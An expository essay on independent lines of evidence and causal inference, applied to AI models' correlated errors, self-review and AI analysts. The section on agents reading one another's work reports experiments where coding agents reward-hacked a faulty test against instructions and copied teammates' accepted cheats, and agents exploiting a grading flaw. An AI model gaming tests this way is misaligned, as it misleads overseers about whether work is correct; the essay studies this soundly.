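A *line of evidence* is a body of evidence together with the method and assumptions that researchers use to interpret it. Lines of evidence show *consilience* when they are of different kinds but support the same conclusion. The word comes from William Whewell, an English philosopher and historian of science, who wrote in 1840 of a "consilience of inductions", in which a conclusion drawn from one class of facts coincides with a conclusion drawn from another. One of his examples was the law of gravitation, which Newton worked out from the motions of planets and moons. The law also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow wobble of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to orbits. Whewell thought that a false theory would be very unlikely to explain a second, seemingly unrelated class of facts by chance.

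Lines of evidence that agree are unlikely to all be wrong only if they are *independent*, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. If five ancient historians who never read one another all report that Julius Caesar seized power in 49 BC, they are probably right. But if all five copied the same lost book, their combined testimony is only about as strong as the book's.

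The philosopher of archaeology Alison Wylie judges whether lines of evidence are independent by the background theories they rely on. Archaeologists need theories from physics, botany, geology and many other fields to interpret what they dig up, and any of these theories could mislead them. Two lines of evidence support each other well when they rely on different theories, so that no single false theory would distort both.

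Suppose an archaeologist dates a burial mound from the decay of radioactive carbon in its charcoal, and also from the style of its pots. Although the first method comes from physics and the second is closer to art history, an error in the radiocarbon timescale would shift both dates in the same direction if archaeologists first worked out when that style was in fashion by radiocarbon-dating other mounds.

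Currie's *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* gives an example of lines of evidence that depend on different assumptions. It considers whether sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, ate the more nutritious plants of their time. Researchers fermented living relatives of those plants in vats to estimate their food value, which assumes that the ancient plants resembled their descendants. Currie then imagines that someone finds remains of the same plants in fossil dung. This second line of evidence depends on the dung having come from a sauropod, but not on how nutritious the plants were. To reject the conclusion, a critic would have to find two unrelated mistakes.

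Someone who dislikes the result of a test can always blame one of the assumptions behind it. That becomes less believable when several tests with different assumptions all give the same result. For this reason, the philosophers Forber and Griffith, whom Currie discusses, regard such convergence as the main source of support for claims about the past.

### Corals and decaying atoms

Geologists date ancient rocks by measuring how much of a radioactive element, such as uranium, has decayed since the rocks' crystals formed. They put the middle of the Devonian period, when fish were diversifying and the first forests appeared, at roughly 380 million years ago. In 1963 the paleontologist John Wells compared this date with a clock that doesn't involve radioactivity.

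Many corals add a fine ridge to their skeleton every day, and the seasons leave broader bands. The number of ridges in a yearly band is therefore roughly the number of days in that year. Years used to have more days, because the tides slow the Earth's rotation and lengthen the day by about 2 seconds every 100,000 years. Over 380 million years this adds up to 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours, so a Devonian day should have lasted about 21.9 hours. The length of the year has hardly changed, and dividing its 8,766 hours by 21.9 gives about 400 days.

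Wells counted about 400 ridges a year on Devonian corals and about 360 on a living species. If the radioactive dates were ten times too old and the Devonian corals had lived only 38 million years ago, he should have counted about 369 ridges a year on them.

The two dating methods can go wrong for different reasons. A crystal can lose lead, which makes it look too young. A coral can skip a ridge in bad weather, and tides slowed the Earth's rotation more at some times than others because the continents moved. It is hard to think of a single cause that would make crystals lose lead and also make corals grow just enough ridges to match the resulting wrong date.

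The coral clock is crude, since Wells had only a few well-preserved specimens and ridges are difficult to count. It could not distinguish 380 million years from 350 million. It still adds a good deal of support, because even a much less precise second line of evidence can rule out a large error in the first. But using different physics doesn't prevent bias in the counting. Someone who knows that the answer ought to be 400 may keep recounting until they get 400. The obvious precaution is to have the ridges counted by someone who doesn't know the expected number.

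### How much agreement is worth

If lines of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independence here means that the result of one line does not change the probability of the others' results, whether we assume the hypothesis is true or false.

Let *p* be the probability that a line of evidence gives a positive result if the hypothesis is true, and *q* the probability that it does so if the hypothesis is false. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9, and three independent positive results have a combined ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

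Now suppose there is a probability *c* of a shared fault that makes every line positive whether the hypothesis is true or not. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *c*, the lines work independently. The probability of *n* positive results is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ* if the hypothesis is true and *c* + (1 − *c*)*qⁿ* if it is false, which gives:

**likelihood ratio = [c + (1 − c)pⁿ] ÷ [c + (1 − c)qⁿ]**

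For three lines and a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault, the numerator is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.729 = 0.743 and the denominator is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051. The ratio is about 14.6 instead of 729. A hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 100 therefore ends up with a 13 per cent probability of being true instead of 88 per cent.

| Agreeing lines | No shared fault | 1% chance of a shared fault | 5% chance of a shared fault |
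|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 40.8 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 729 | 66.6 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 35.5 | 7.6 |

If *c* is the probability of a shared fault that makes every line of evidence agree, the likelihood ratio from their agreement cannot exceed 1/*c*. When *c* is 5 per cent, the limit is 20, because a false hypothesis will produce full agreement at least 5 per cent of the time. Reducing *c* from 5 per cent to 1 per cent strengthens the evidence far more than adding lines subject to the same fault.

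The ratio in the table eventually falls as more lines agree. Even if the hypothesis is true, ten working lines that are each right 90 per cent of the time will all be positive only about 35 per cent of the time, so we should expect at least one negative result. When there is none, a shared fault becomes a better explanation of the agreement.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through a similar case with a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A laboratory test for a trace element indicates whether the clay is British or Italian, but is wrong 30 per cent of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element on purpose, and for those pots the test is positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. Five positive tests in a row make a British origin about 95 per cent probable. Further positive tests lower that probability, to about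 62 per cent after twenty.

Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern when witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If one line-up in 10,000 is badly biased against the suspect, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty.

The fall is permanent only if the fault makes the test completely uninformative. If the test on the doctored pots were still slightly informative, the probability would drop at first, but enough repetitions would raise it again. In practice, few people know *c* well enough to say where the peak lies, so the ceiling is more useful.

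### When repeating the same test confirms more

According to what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than repetition does, other things being equal. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) analysed a simple model in which the thesis can fail, because a hypothesis sometimes gains more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. They had announced this result in a preprint (Hartmann and Bovens 2001).

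In their model an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or broken. A broken instrument gives a positive report at random, with probability *a*, regardless of the truth. A researcher who has one positive report can get a second from the same instrument or from a new one. If the instruments report directly on the hypothesis, the likelihood ratios for two positive reports are:

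- same instrument: [r + (1 − r)a²] ÷ [(1 − r)a²]
- two instruments: ([r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [(1 − r)a])²

If *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.2, the instrument is probably broken, but a broken one seldom gives a positive report. Two positive reports from the same instrument then give a likelihood ratio of 7.25, compared with 5.06 for one positive report from each of two instruments. The repeated result is stronger evidence because a broken instrument would give two positives only 4 per cent of the time, so the second report is also evidence that the instrument works, which makes the first report more credible. With two instruments, each report is mostly evidence for the reliability of its own instrument.

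If the instruments are probably good, the usual advice is right. With *r* = 0.8 and the same *a*, the ratios are 101 for repetition and 441 for variety. In this model, repetition gives stronger support only when (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) is greater than one half.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that broken instruments behave randomly. But a badly calibrated scale is wrong by the same amount every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random faults with systematic bias and found that varied evidence regained its advantage. This happens because, if a broken instrument always gives a positive report, we learn nothing new from its second one.

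In extensions of Claveau's model, the thesis can still fail even when the sources are probably reliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that both models treat an unreliable instrument's output as totally irrelevant, when real instruments are usually somewhere between reliable and uninformative.

Bovens and Hartmann's argument would reasonably support asking one AI the same question twenty times if the AI's mistakes were random. Some are, but a model that has learned a common mistake will tend to repeat it, which makes it much closer to Claveau's biased instrument.

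### Evidence from other past events

Currie thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to smoking guns and independent lines of evidence, both of which connect a past event to its traces in the present. Historical scientists also learn about one past event from another, because the way one happened depended on the way the other did.

Ice covered all or nearly all of the Earth several times before animals became abundant. Tens of millions of years later, animal life diversified rapidly in the Cambrian explosion. Considering these events together supports two inferences without new geological samples. The ancestors of the Cambrian animals must have lived through the ice, which is a reason to think that some open water remained. The ice may also have contributed to the explosion by isolating small populations, which then evolved separately.

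Currie's main example is whether sauropods were warm-blooded. They grew from about 5 kilograms to 10,000 times that weight in around 20 years, which appears too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But warm-blooded animals need a lot of food. A 5-ton elephant spends 16 hours a day eating, and the largest sauropods weighed 50 tons, so if they were warm-blooded, they must have been very efficient eaters.

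A long neck let a sauropod reach plants over a wide area without moving its body. It could support such a neck because its head was small, and its head could be small because it didn't need heavy chewing teeth like a mammal's. Swallowing leaves whole saved time but required an enormous gut, which only a very large animal could carry. Each part of this account makes the others more likely, and Currie calls such explanations *mutually supporting*.

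Currie doesn't want coherence to replace the other methods, and says historical scientists are opportunists who use whatever works. This seems right, and it corrects a possible misreading of the multiplication rule. Lines of evidence can concern the same facts, as long as the ways they could be wrong are separate.

Double counting is easier when one hypothesis is used to support another. The growth of sauropod bones supports the idea that sauropods were warm-blooded, which in turn supports the idea that they ate efficiently. Citing efficient eating as further support for warm blood, without separate evidence that sauropods ate efficiently, would count the bones twice. Currie avoids this because the account of how sauropods ate has its own evidence, including fossil teeth and calculations of how much energy a long neck saves.

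Cleland has objected that coherent narratives about the past are too speculative to count for much. Currie answers that the links between events come from theories scientists can test, such as those about what living animals of a given size need to eat. This condition is essential with AI because language models are very good at writing coherent accounts. Coherence alone is therefore weak evidence, and each link needs support from outside the narrative.

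### Do several AI models count as several lines?

Models that different companies train separately are not fully independent, because the companies use much of the same text and similar methods. If a mistaken theory fills the textbooks, all the models will have been trained on it, so their agreement could come from a single source, as it did for the historians who copied one lost book.

Researchers can measure how often AI models make the same mistakes by testing them on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of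 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

Some of this agreement on wrong answers probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would attract people too. That makes the result less surprising, but it is just as troubling, because the error is shared whatever its cause, and questions about the past have many tempting wrong answers.

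Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different makers and designs. This is evidence against the hope that better models will also be more independent.

If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula treats the judges as equivalent to *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

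All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and those unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, or odds of about 10 to 1. If the models' errors had been independent, the verdicts should have been right 99.99 per cent of the time, or about 10,000 to 1. Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, and that cleverer ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

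Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models on the same kinds of task and still got only about two effective votes.

The newest models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

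Including models that make different mistakes can improve a panel somewhat, but that difference alone doesn't make an inaccurate model useful. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had little correlation with those of small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90 to 91.5 per cent. The three leading models did better on their own, with 93.3 per cent. Li and colleagues had more success by replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker ones, which made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate.

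All these tasks have an accepted answer. Asking for hypotheses is more open-ended, and the evidence there is less clear. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that responses from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent. Many of the models compared time to a river.

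Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will look similar even if they contain different ideas. When they compared only answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still passed the threshold of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two or three times as often, so some of the effect remained. In a fresh sample from 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the responses mentioned a river, but the sample also included dozens of rarer comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues add that nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, which might also favour rivers.

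Both papers suggest that researchers looking for hypotheses about the past treat the most common AI answer as the most conventional one. It may well be right, but the number of models that give it is a poor guide to how likely that is. Disagreement is more informative, because when two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong and a researcher knows which claims to check.

### A model that reviews itself

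Asking a model to check its own work adds even less independence than asking a second model, at least for mistakes that come from errors in its background knowledge. If a model dates a pottery style 500 years too early, it will make that error when writing an argument and miss it when checking the argument. Kim and colleagues saw this between related models. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct.

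Changing the details of the procedure does not remove the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting point. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the prompt style made no measurable difference on the study's main test.

Self-review is still useful. In an experiment by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, an AI reviewer read programs written by another copy of the same model and rejected 171 of the 172 that cheated. The cheating was visible in the code, so the reviewer needed no outside knowledge to recognize it. A model may likewise catch an arithmetical slip or a missing step in its own historical argument, but it is much less likely to detect that a premise it accepts is false.

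### When agents read one another's work

Even models that make different mistakes can lose their independence if they communicate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, and no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the problem.

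Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs. When the file contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest programs.

Agreement is weaker evidence when agents can see each other's work. If six agents each cheat 7 per cent of the time independently, all six will cheat about once in 8.5 million attempts, so six matching answers would be excellent evidence that nobody cheated. But if five agents can see that a teammate's cheat was accepted, the chance that all five follow it is about 73 per cent. The six answers look the same in both cases, and readers can distinguish them only with a record of who read what.

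After the AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file still cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and the system labelled nothing as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The habit also carried over to a new problem. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent, which suggests that clearing a model's memory between tasks restores much of its independence.

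Vaid's experiments used programming tasks and, in most cases, a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. The experiments are therefore better evidence that agents can spread an error than of how often they will. Vaid also did not test whether agents copy a mistaken interpretation, such as a misreading of a layer of ash. There is reason to expect that they would, because a plausible interpretation breaks no rule and so gives an agent less reason to resist it.

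The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on proofs of 71 conjectures. One of them discovered a flaw in the program that graded the proofs, and within 27 minutes the trick had spread to the others through a shared library. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the others' work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

Communication can correct errors as well as spread them. In one of Vaid's experiments, one cheater in the file led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. Keeping agents apart permanently would lose this benefit, so a sensible compromise is to have every agent record its answer before seeing the others', count the agreement among those first answers, and then let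 the agents discuss them.

### Restoring independence

Having agents give their first answers separately prevents them from copying one another, but the models have still learned from the same sources. A second line of evidence requires different data, collected with different instruments and interpreted with different physical assumptions.

Suppose five AI models are given the same excavation reports, and all generate the explanation that drought led people to abandon an ancient town. Their agreement counts as one line of evidence at most, because they all drew on the same reports. A geologist who drills into a nearby lake bed and finds salts that form when water evaporates adds a second. A chemist who finds signs of drought in the oxygen isotopes of a stalagmite from a local cave adds a third, because what could mislead the chemist, such as a change in where the rain came from, would not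 put salt in the lake.

It helps to list what could make each line of evidence wrong and check whether any source of error appears more than once. Here, the dating method might. If the geologist dates the lake mud with radiocarbon and archaeologists have dated the town the same way, an error in the radiocarbon timescale would shift the dates of the drought and the abandonment together. Their order might still be right, but the dates would no longer match a written chronicle. Uranium decay provides a separate date for the stalagmite. An AI reconstruction of the region's rainfall would add no independent evidence if its makers built it from the same mud and stalagmite.

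AI can help with this work as long as it doesn't introduce the same error into every line of evidence. If one model interprets the mud, the isotopes and the excavation reports, and has information about the suspected drought, it can bias all three interpretations toward drought. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving each dataset to a different analyst, human or AI, and withholding the hypothesis and the other results.

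With the invented figures used earlier, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 14.6 for three agreeing models with a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault. Adding seven more models that give the same answer lowers the ratio to 7.6. Adding a single positive result from the lake to the original three models raises it to about 131, if that result is as reliable as one model and shares none of the models' faults.

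## Ruling out other causes in observational data

Independent lines of evidence may show that a drought came just before people abandoned a town, but the drought may not be why they left. A volcanic eruption could have caused the drought and also ruined the harvests with ash, driving people out. The eruption would then be a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither affects the other.

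Cigarette lighters are a simpler example. Suppose that 10 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers get lung cancer, and that 90 per cent of people who carry a lighter smoke, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't. Then 9.1 per cent of lighter carriers get lung cancer, compared with 1.9 per cent of everyone else, even though lighters don't cause it. If a researcher compares smokers who carry lighters with smokers who don't, the difference disappears.

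Epidemiologists call this *adjusting* for smoking. It works only for confounders someone has thought of and measured. An experimenter doesn't have to think of them all, because a coin toss that decides who gets a treatment has nothing to do with anyone's genes, income or habits. Researchers who can't assign treatments at random have several partial substitutes.

### Smoking and lung cancer

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, even after adjusting for many other factors, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and researchers could not adjust for a gene they had not identified.

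Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by working out how strong the effect of such a gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies a carrier's risk of cancer by *g*. If a share *s* of smokers and a share *n* of non-smokers carry it, the apparent effect of smoking is:

**risk ratio = [1 + (g − 1)s] ÷ [1 + (g − 1)n]**

When the gene is more common among smokers, this ratio cannot exceed *s*/*n*. Even if the gene were so dangerous that nearly all cancers occurred in carriers, smokers would have more cancer only in proportion to how much more common carriers were among them. For example, if 80 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by 1,000, smokers would have 7.9 times the risk. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

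The ratio can't exceed *g* either, so the gene must also multiply the risk by at least nine. A gene that barely met one of these minimums would have to far exceed the other. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a stricter condition, under which a gene equally strong in both respects would need a factor of about 17.5 for each.

Cornfield's condition rules out many candidates with little data. A characteristic found in more than a ninth of non-smokers can't be nine times as common among smokers, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need to have it. The condition therefore rules out city life, for example, if more than a ninth of non-smokers live in cities. Cornfield and colleagues also considered age, sex, marital status, diagnostic practices and environmental exposure. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) stresses that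 a calculation about unknown confounders does not replace careful attention to the known ones.

Fisher was partly right. Geneticists found variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking and also directly affect the risk of lung cancer. But *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) reports that, among people who smoke the same amount, the odds of lung cancer are only about 1.7 times as high for those with two copies as for those with none. A gene with this effect could produce a risk ratio of at most about 1.7, however common it was among smokers.

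This form of the condition assumes a single confounder that people either have or lack, although *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) extends it to other kinds. Several weak confounders might together explain an association that none of them could explain alone. The argument also takes the ninefold ratio as given, so it does not rule out errors from chance, faulty memories or a poor choice of patients. It was persuasive mainly because the ratio was so large. If smokers had had 1.3 times the risk, a confounder not much more than 1.3 times as common among them might have explained it, and differences in income or diet can easily be that large.

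### Natural experiments

Sometimes events put people in different conditions for reasons that have little to do with their other characteristics. John Snow used such a *natural experiment* to study London's cholera epidemic of 1854. Two water companies had laid pipes along the same streets and often supplied neighbouring houses. One had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, while the other still drew water from the dirty part of the Thames. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses that used the dirty water, and 37 per 10,000 that used the cleaner water. Rich and poor people bought water from both companies, so poverty was not a good explanation for the difference.

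Snow's argument assumes that the two groups of customers did not differ in anything else that affects cholera. Researchers can check this for income or age, but not for characteristics they haven't measured.

Natural experiments also leave researchers with many choices about how to analyse the data. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents re-examine 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments. In one of these experiments, the US financial regulator changed short-selling rules for some stocks but not others. For each paper, the agents listed the choices behind the main claim, such as which firms to include, and rated the options for each choice. They then recalculated the result under every combination of defensible options for the most important choices.

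On average, the papers' claims kept their published direction in 68 per cent of these combinations, but they were also statistically significant in only 25 per cent. Significance here means that a result at least as strong would occur less than 10 per cent of the time if there were no effect. These figures probably make the literature look worse than it is. The agents reproduced the original estimate for 42 per cent of all the claims, but for 15 of the 18 where they had found the authors' data or code, so some of the failures may come from imperfectly rebuilt data. Gao and Xiao also point out that a true effect can lose significance when an option adds noise.

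### Negative controls and triangulation

Researchers can look for confounding by testing an outcome that the suspected cause could not affect, which *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* calls a *negative control outcome*. If the suspected cause and this outcome are still associated, something else must be responsible.

In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues reported that elderly Americans vaccinated against flu were 44 per cent less likely to die during the flu season than those who were not. But the vaccinated group was 61 per cent less likely to die before the season began, when there was hardly any flu for the vaccine to prevent. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated.

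A negative control is useful only if it shares the confounders of the outcome researchers care about. Deaths from lightning would have been a poor choice here, because frail people are no more likely than others to be struck. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to write down beforehand which biases they expect and in which direction. Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls* warns that measurement error can produce an association not caused by confounding, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and make a confounded study look unbiased.

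*Triangulation* means studying the same causal question with methods that have different biases. In their 1950 study, Doll and Hill asked patients about their past smoking, but people with lung cancer may remember their habits differently from people without it. Doll and Hill later avoided this problem by recording the smoking habits of British doctors first and then waiting to see who fell ill. But if a gene made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, as Fisher suggested, it could have biased both studies in the same way.

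Identical twins provide a better test of the gene because they share it. In 2017 Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues examined pairs of Nordic twins in which one had smoked and the other never had. Among identical twins, the smoker developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the non-smoker. This method has other weaknesses. *Are there non-linear relationships between alcohol consumption and long-term health?*, a review of similar methods for studying alcohol, notes that relatives who differ in the relevant habit can be hard to find and may also differ in other parts of their lives.

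Triangulation is most convincing when the methods are biased in opposite directions. If one study's bias exaggerates the effect and another's hides it, their results should disagree unless the biases are small.

### Fingerprints in the atmosphere

Climate scientists can't compare the Earth with a copy that has no factories, but they can use physics to work out what pattern of changes each possible cause of warming would produce. They call this pattern the cause's *fingerprint*.

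| Possible cause | Lower atmosphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide | Warms | Cools |
| A brighter Sun | Warms | Warms |
| A large volcanic eruption | Cools for a few years | Warms for a few years |
| Loss of ozone | Changes little | Cools |

Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere by absorbing heat that the ground radiates upward. In the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, adding carbon dioxide mainly makes the air radiate more heat into space. Measurements from balloons and satellites show that the lower atmosphere has warmed over recent decades while the stratosphere has cooled, a pattern that a brighter Sun alone would not produce.

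A brighter Sun could warm the lower atmosphere while a loss of ozone cooled the air above, producing the same pattern of warming and cooling. To rule out this combination, scientists need to know the size of each change as well as its direction. Direct satellite measurements since 1978 also show no upward trend in the Sun's brightness.

### Null models and blind analysis

The methods so far deal with rival causes, but a pattern may also be due to chance. Suppose an AI reports that people in a region tended to abandon their towns after dry decades. A researcher can test whether chance could explain this pattern with a null model, the kind of simulation that could show whether the Nazca figures are unusually close to paths.

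1. Choose a measure of the pattern, such as average rainfall in the ten years before each town emptied.
2. Create artificial data in which rainfall has no connection with the towns, for example by sliding the whole rainfall record forwards or backwards by a random number of years.
3. Calculate the measure again, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often the artificial data give a result at least as strong as the real one.

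If 300 of 1,000 artificial drought records match the abandonment as well as the real record does, the real match is probably a coincidence. This test is reliable only if the artificial records keep the other features of the real data. Dry years, for example, tend to come in runs. Shuffling the years individually would break up those runs and make long droughts look much rarer than they are. A null model also can't rule out a confounder, because an eruption that caused both the drought and the abandonment would produce a real association.

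*Blind analysis* keeps the analysts' wishes from influencing the result. Someone outside the team first disguises the data, perhaps by adding a secret number to every result. The team uses the disguised data to decide which measurements to discard and which corrections to make. It then freezes the method, removes the disguise and reports the result, whatever it is. The Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, has disguised its measurements of galaxy shapes by a secret factor.

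People who can see their results as they work tend to stop looking for mistakes once a result looks right. For example, someone who expects to find 400 ridges on a coral may recount until they get 400. Blinding prevents this by hiding the result until the analysis is settled, but it doesn't help if everyone agrees on a bad method.

### An audit of KOSMOS

*When AI Does Science*, a November 2025 audit of the AI scientist KOSMOS, used null models to check hypotheses in radiation biology. Researchers could test all of these hypotheses further by irradiating more cells or following more patients, but the audit's checks needed only existing data, which makes them relevant to fields where experiments are impossible.

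KOSMOS had proposed three hypotheses, the second about the genes OGT and CDO1. For each hypothesis, the auditors compared the genes KOSMOS had picked with genes picked at random from the same data.

| Hypothesis | Null model | Result for KOSMOS's genes | Random picks that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Activity of DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts the response of genes controlled by the protein p53 | 10,000 random sets of five genes | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Not supported |
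| 2a. OGT activity predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes | 10,000 random genes | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 breast cancer cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| 2b. CDO1 activity predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 10,000 random genes | Correlation of 0.70 across the same 16 lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
| 3. Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 5,000 random sets of twelve genes | Concordance index of 0.613 in 248 patients (guessing gives 0.5); hazard ratio of 2.46 | 1.66% on the index; 37.4% on the hazard ratio | Uncertain |

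The auditors called the first hypothesis false, which is too strong. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would occur by chance one time in twelve, so these data could hardly have confirmed or refuted the hypothesis.

The CDO1 result may be weaker than it looks. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well, and KOSMOS had picked CDO1 after analysing the same data. If KOSMOS effectively searched thousands of genes, it was bound to find some that did this well. A fairer null model would repeat the whole search on data with no real effect and record the best gene each time. The auditors acknowledge that new data would be better.

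The twelve prostate genes ranked patients by risk better than 98 per cent of the random sets. But their hazard ratio, which measures how steeply the rate of recurrence rises with the genes' activity, was typical of those sets. The auditors suspect that the genes mostly track how fast cells are dividing, as many other sets of genes would.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Null models do not show how the result would change if someone else analysed the data. In one study, 73 teams of social scientists used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Researchers have now repeated such studies with AI agents as the analysts.

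Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for an American stock market fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it shrank by 4.6 per cent. In some ways the agents varied less than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line, whereas 58 per cent of the human teams in an earlier study used a method that no agent tried. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this uniformity.

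Written reviews by other AIs hardly reduced the spread. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, many converged, but mostly by imitation. In measuring trading volume, 87 per cent of agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

An AI can also reach different conclusions from the same request. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found differences between runs with identical settings, and recommends doing many runs with models from at least two companies.

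Prompts can push an AI's conclusions towards a wanted result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets from four models. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, and others told the AI to look hard for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two kinds of prompt by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, which narrowed but did not close the gap. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect on its own.

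Two studies of whether immigration affects attitudes to welfare disagree about whether giving an AI agent a belief is enough to bias its analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a belief for or against immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the team shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare. Expert reviewers could not reliably filter out the biased work, because the reports, judged individually, were mostly sound. The reviewers checked 40 reports on this and three other questions, and in 31 of them a majority of reviewers found no major error.

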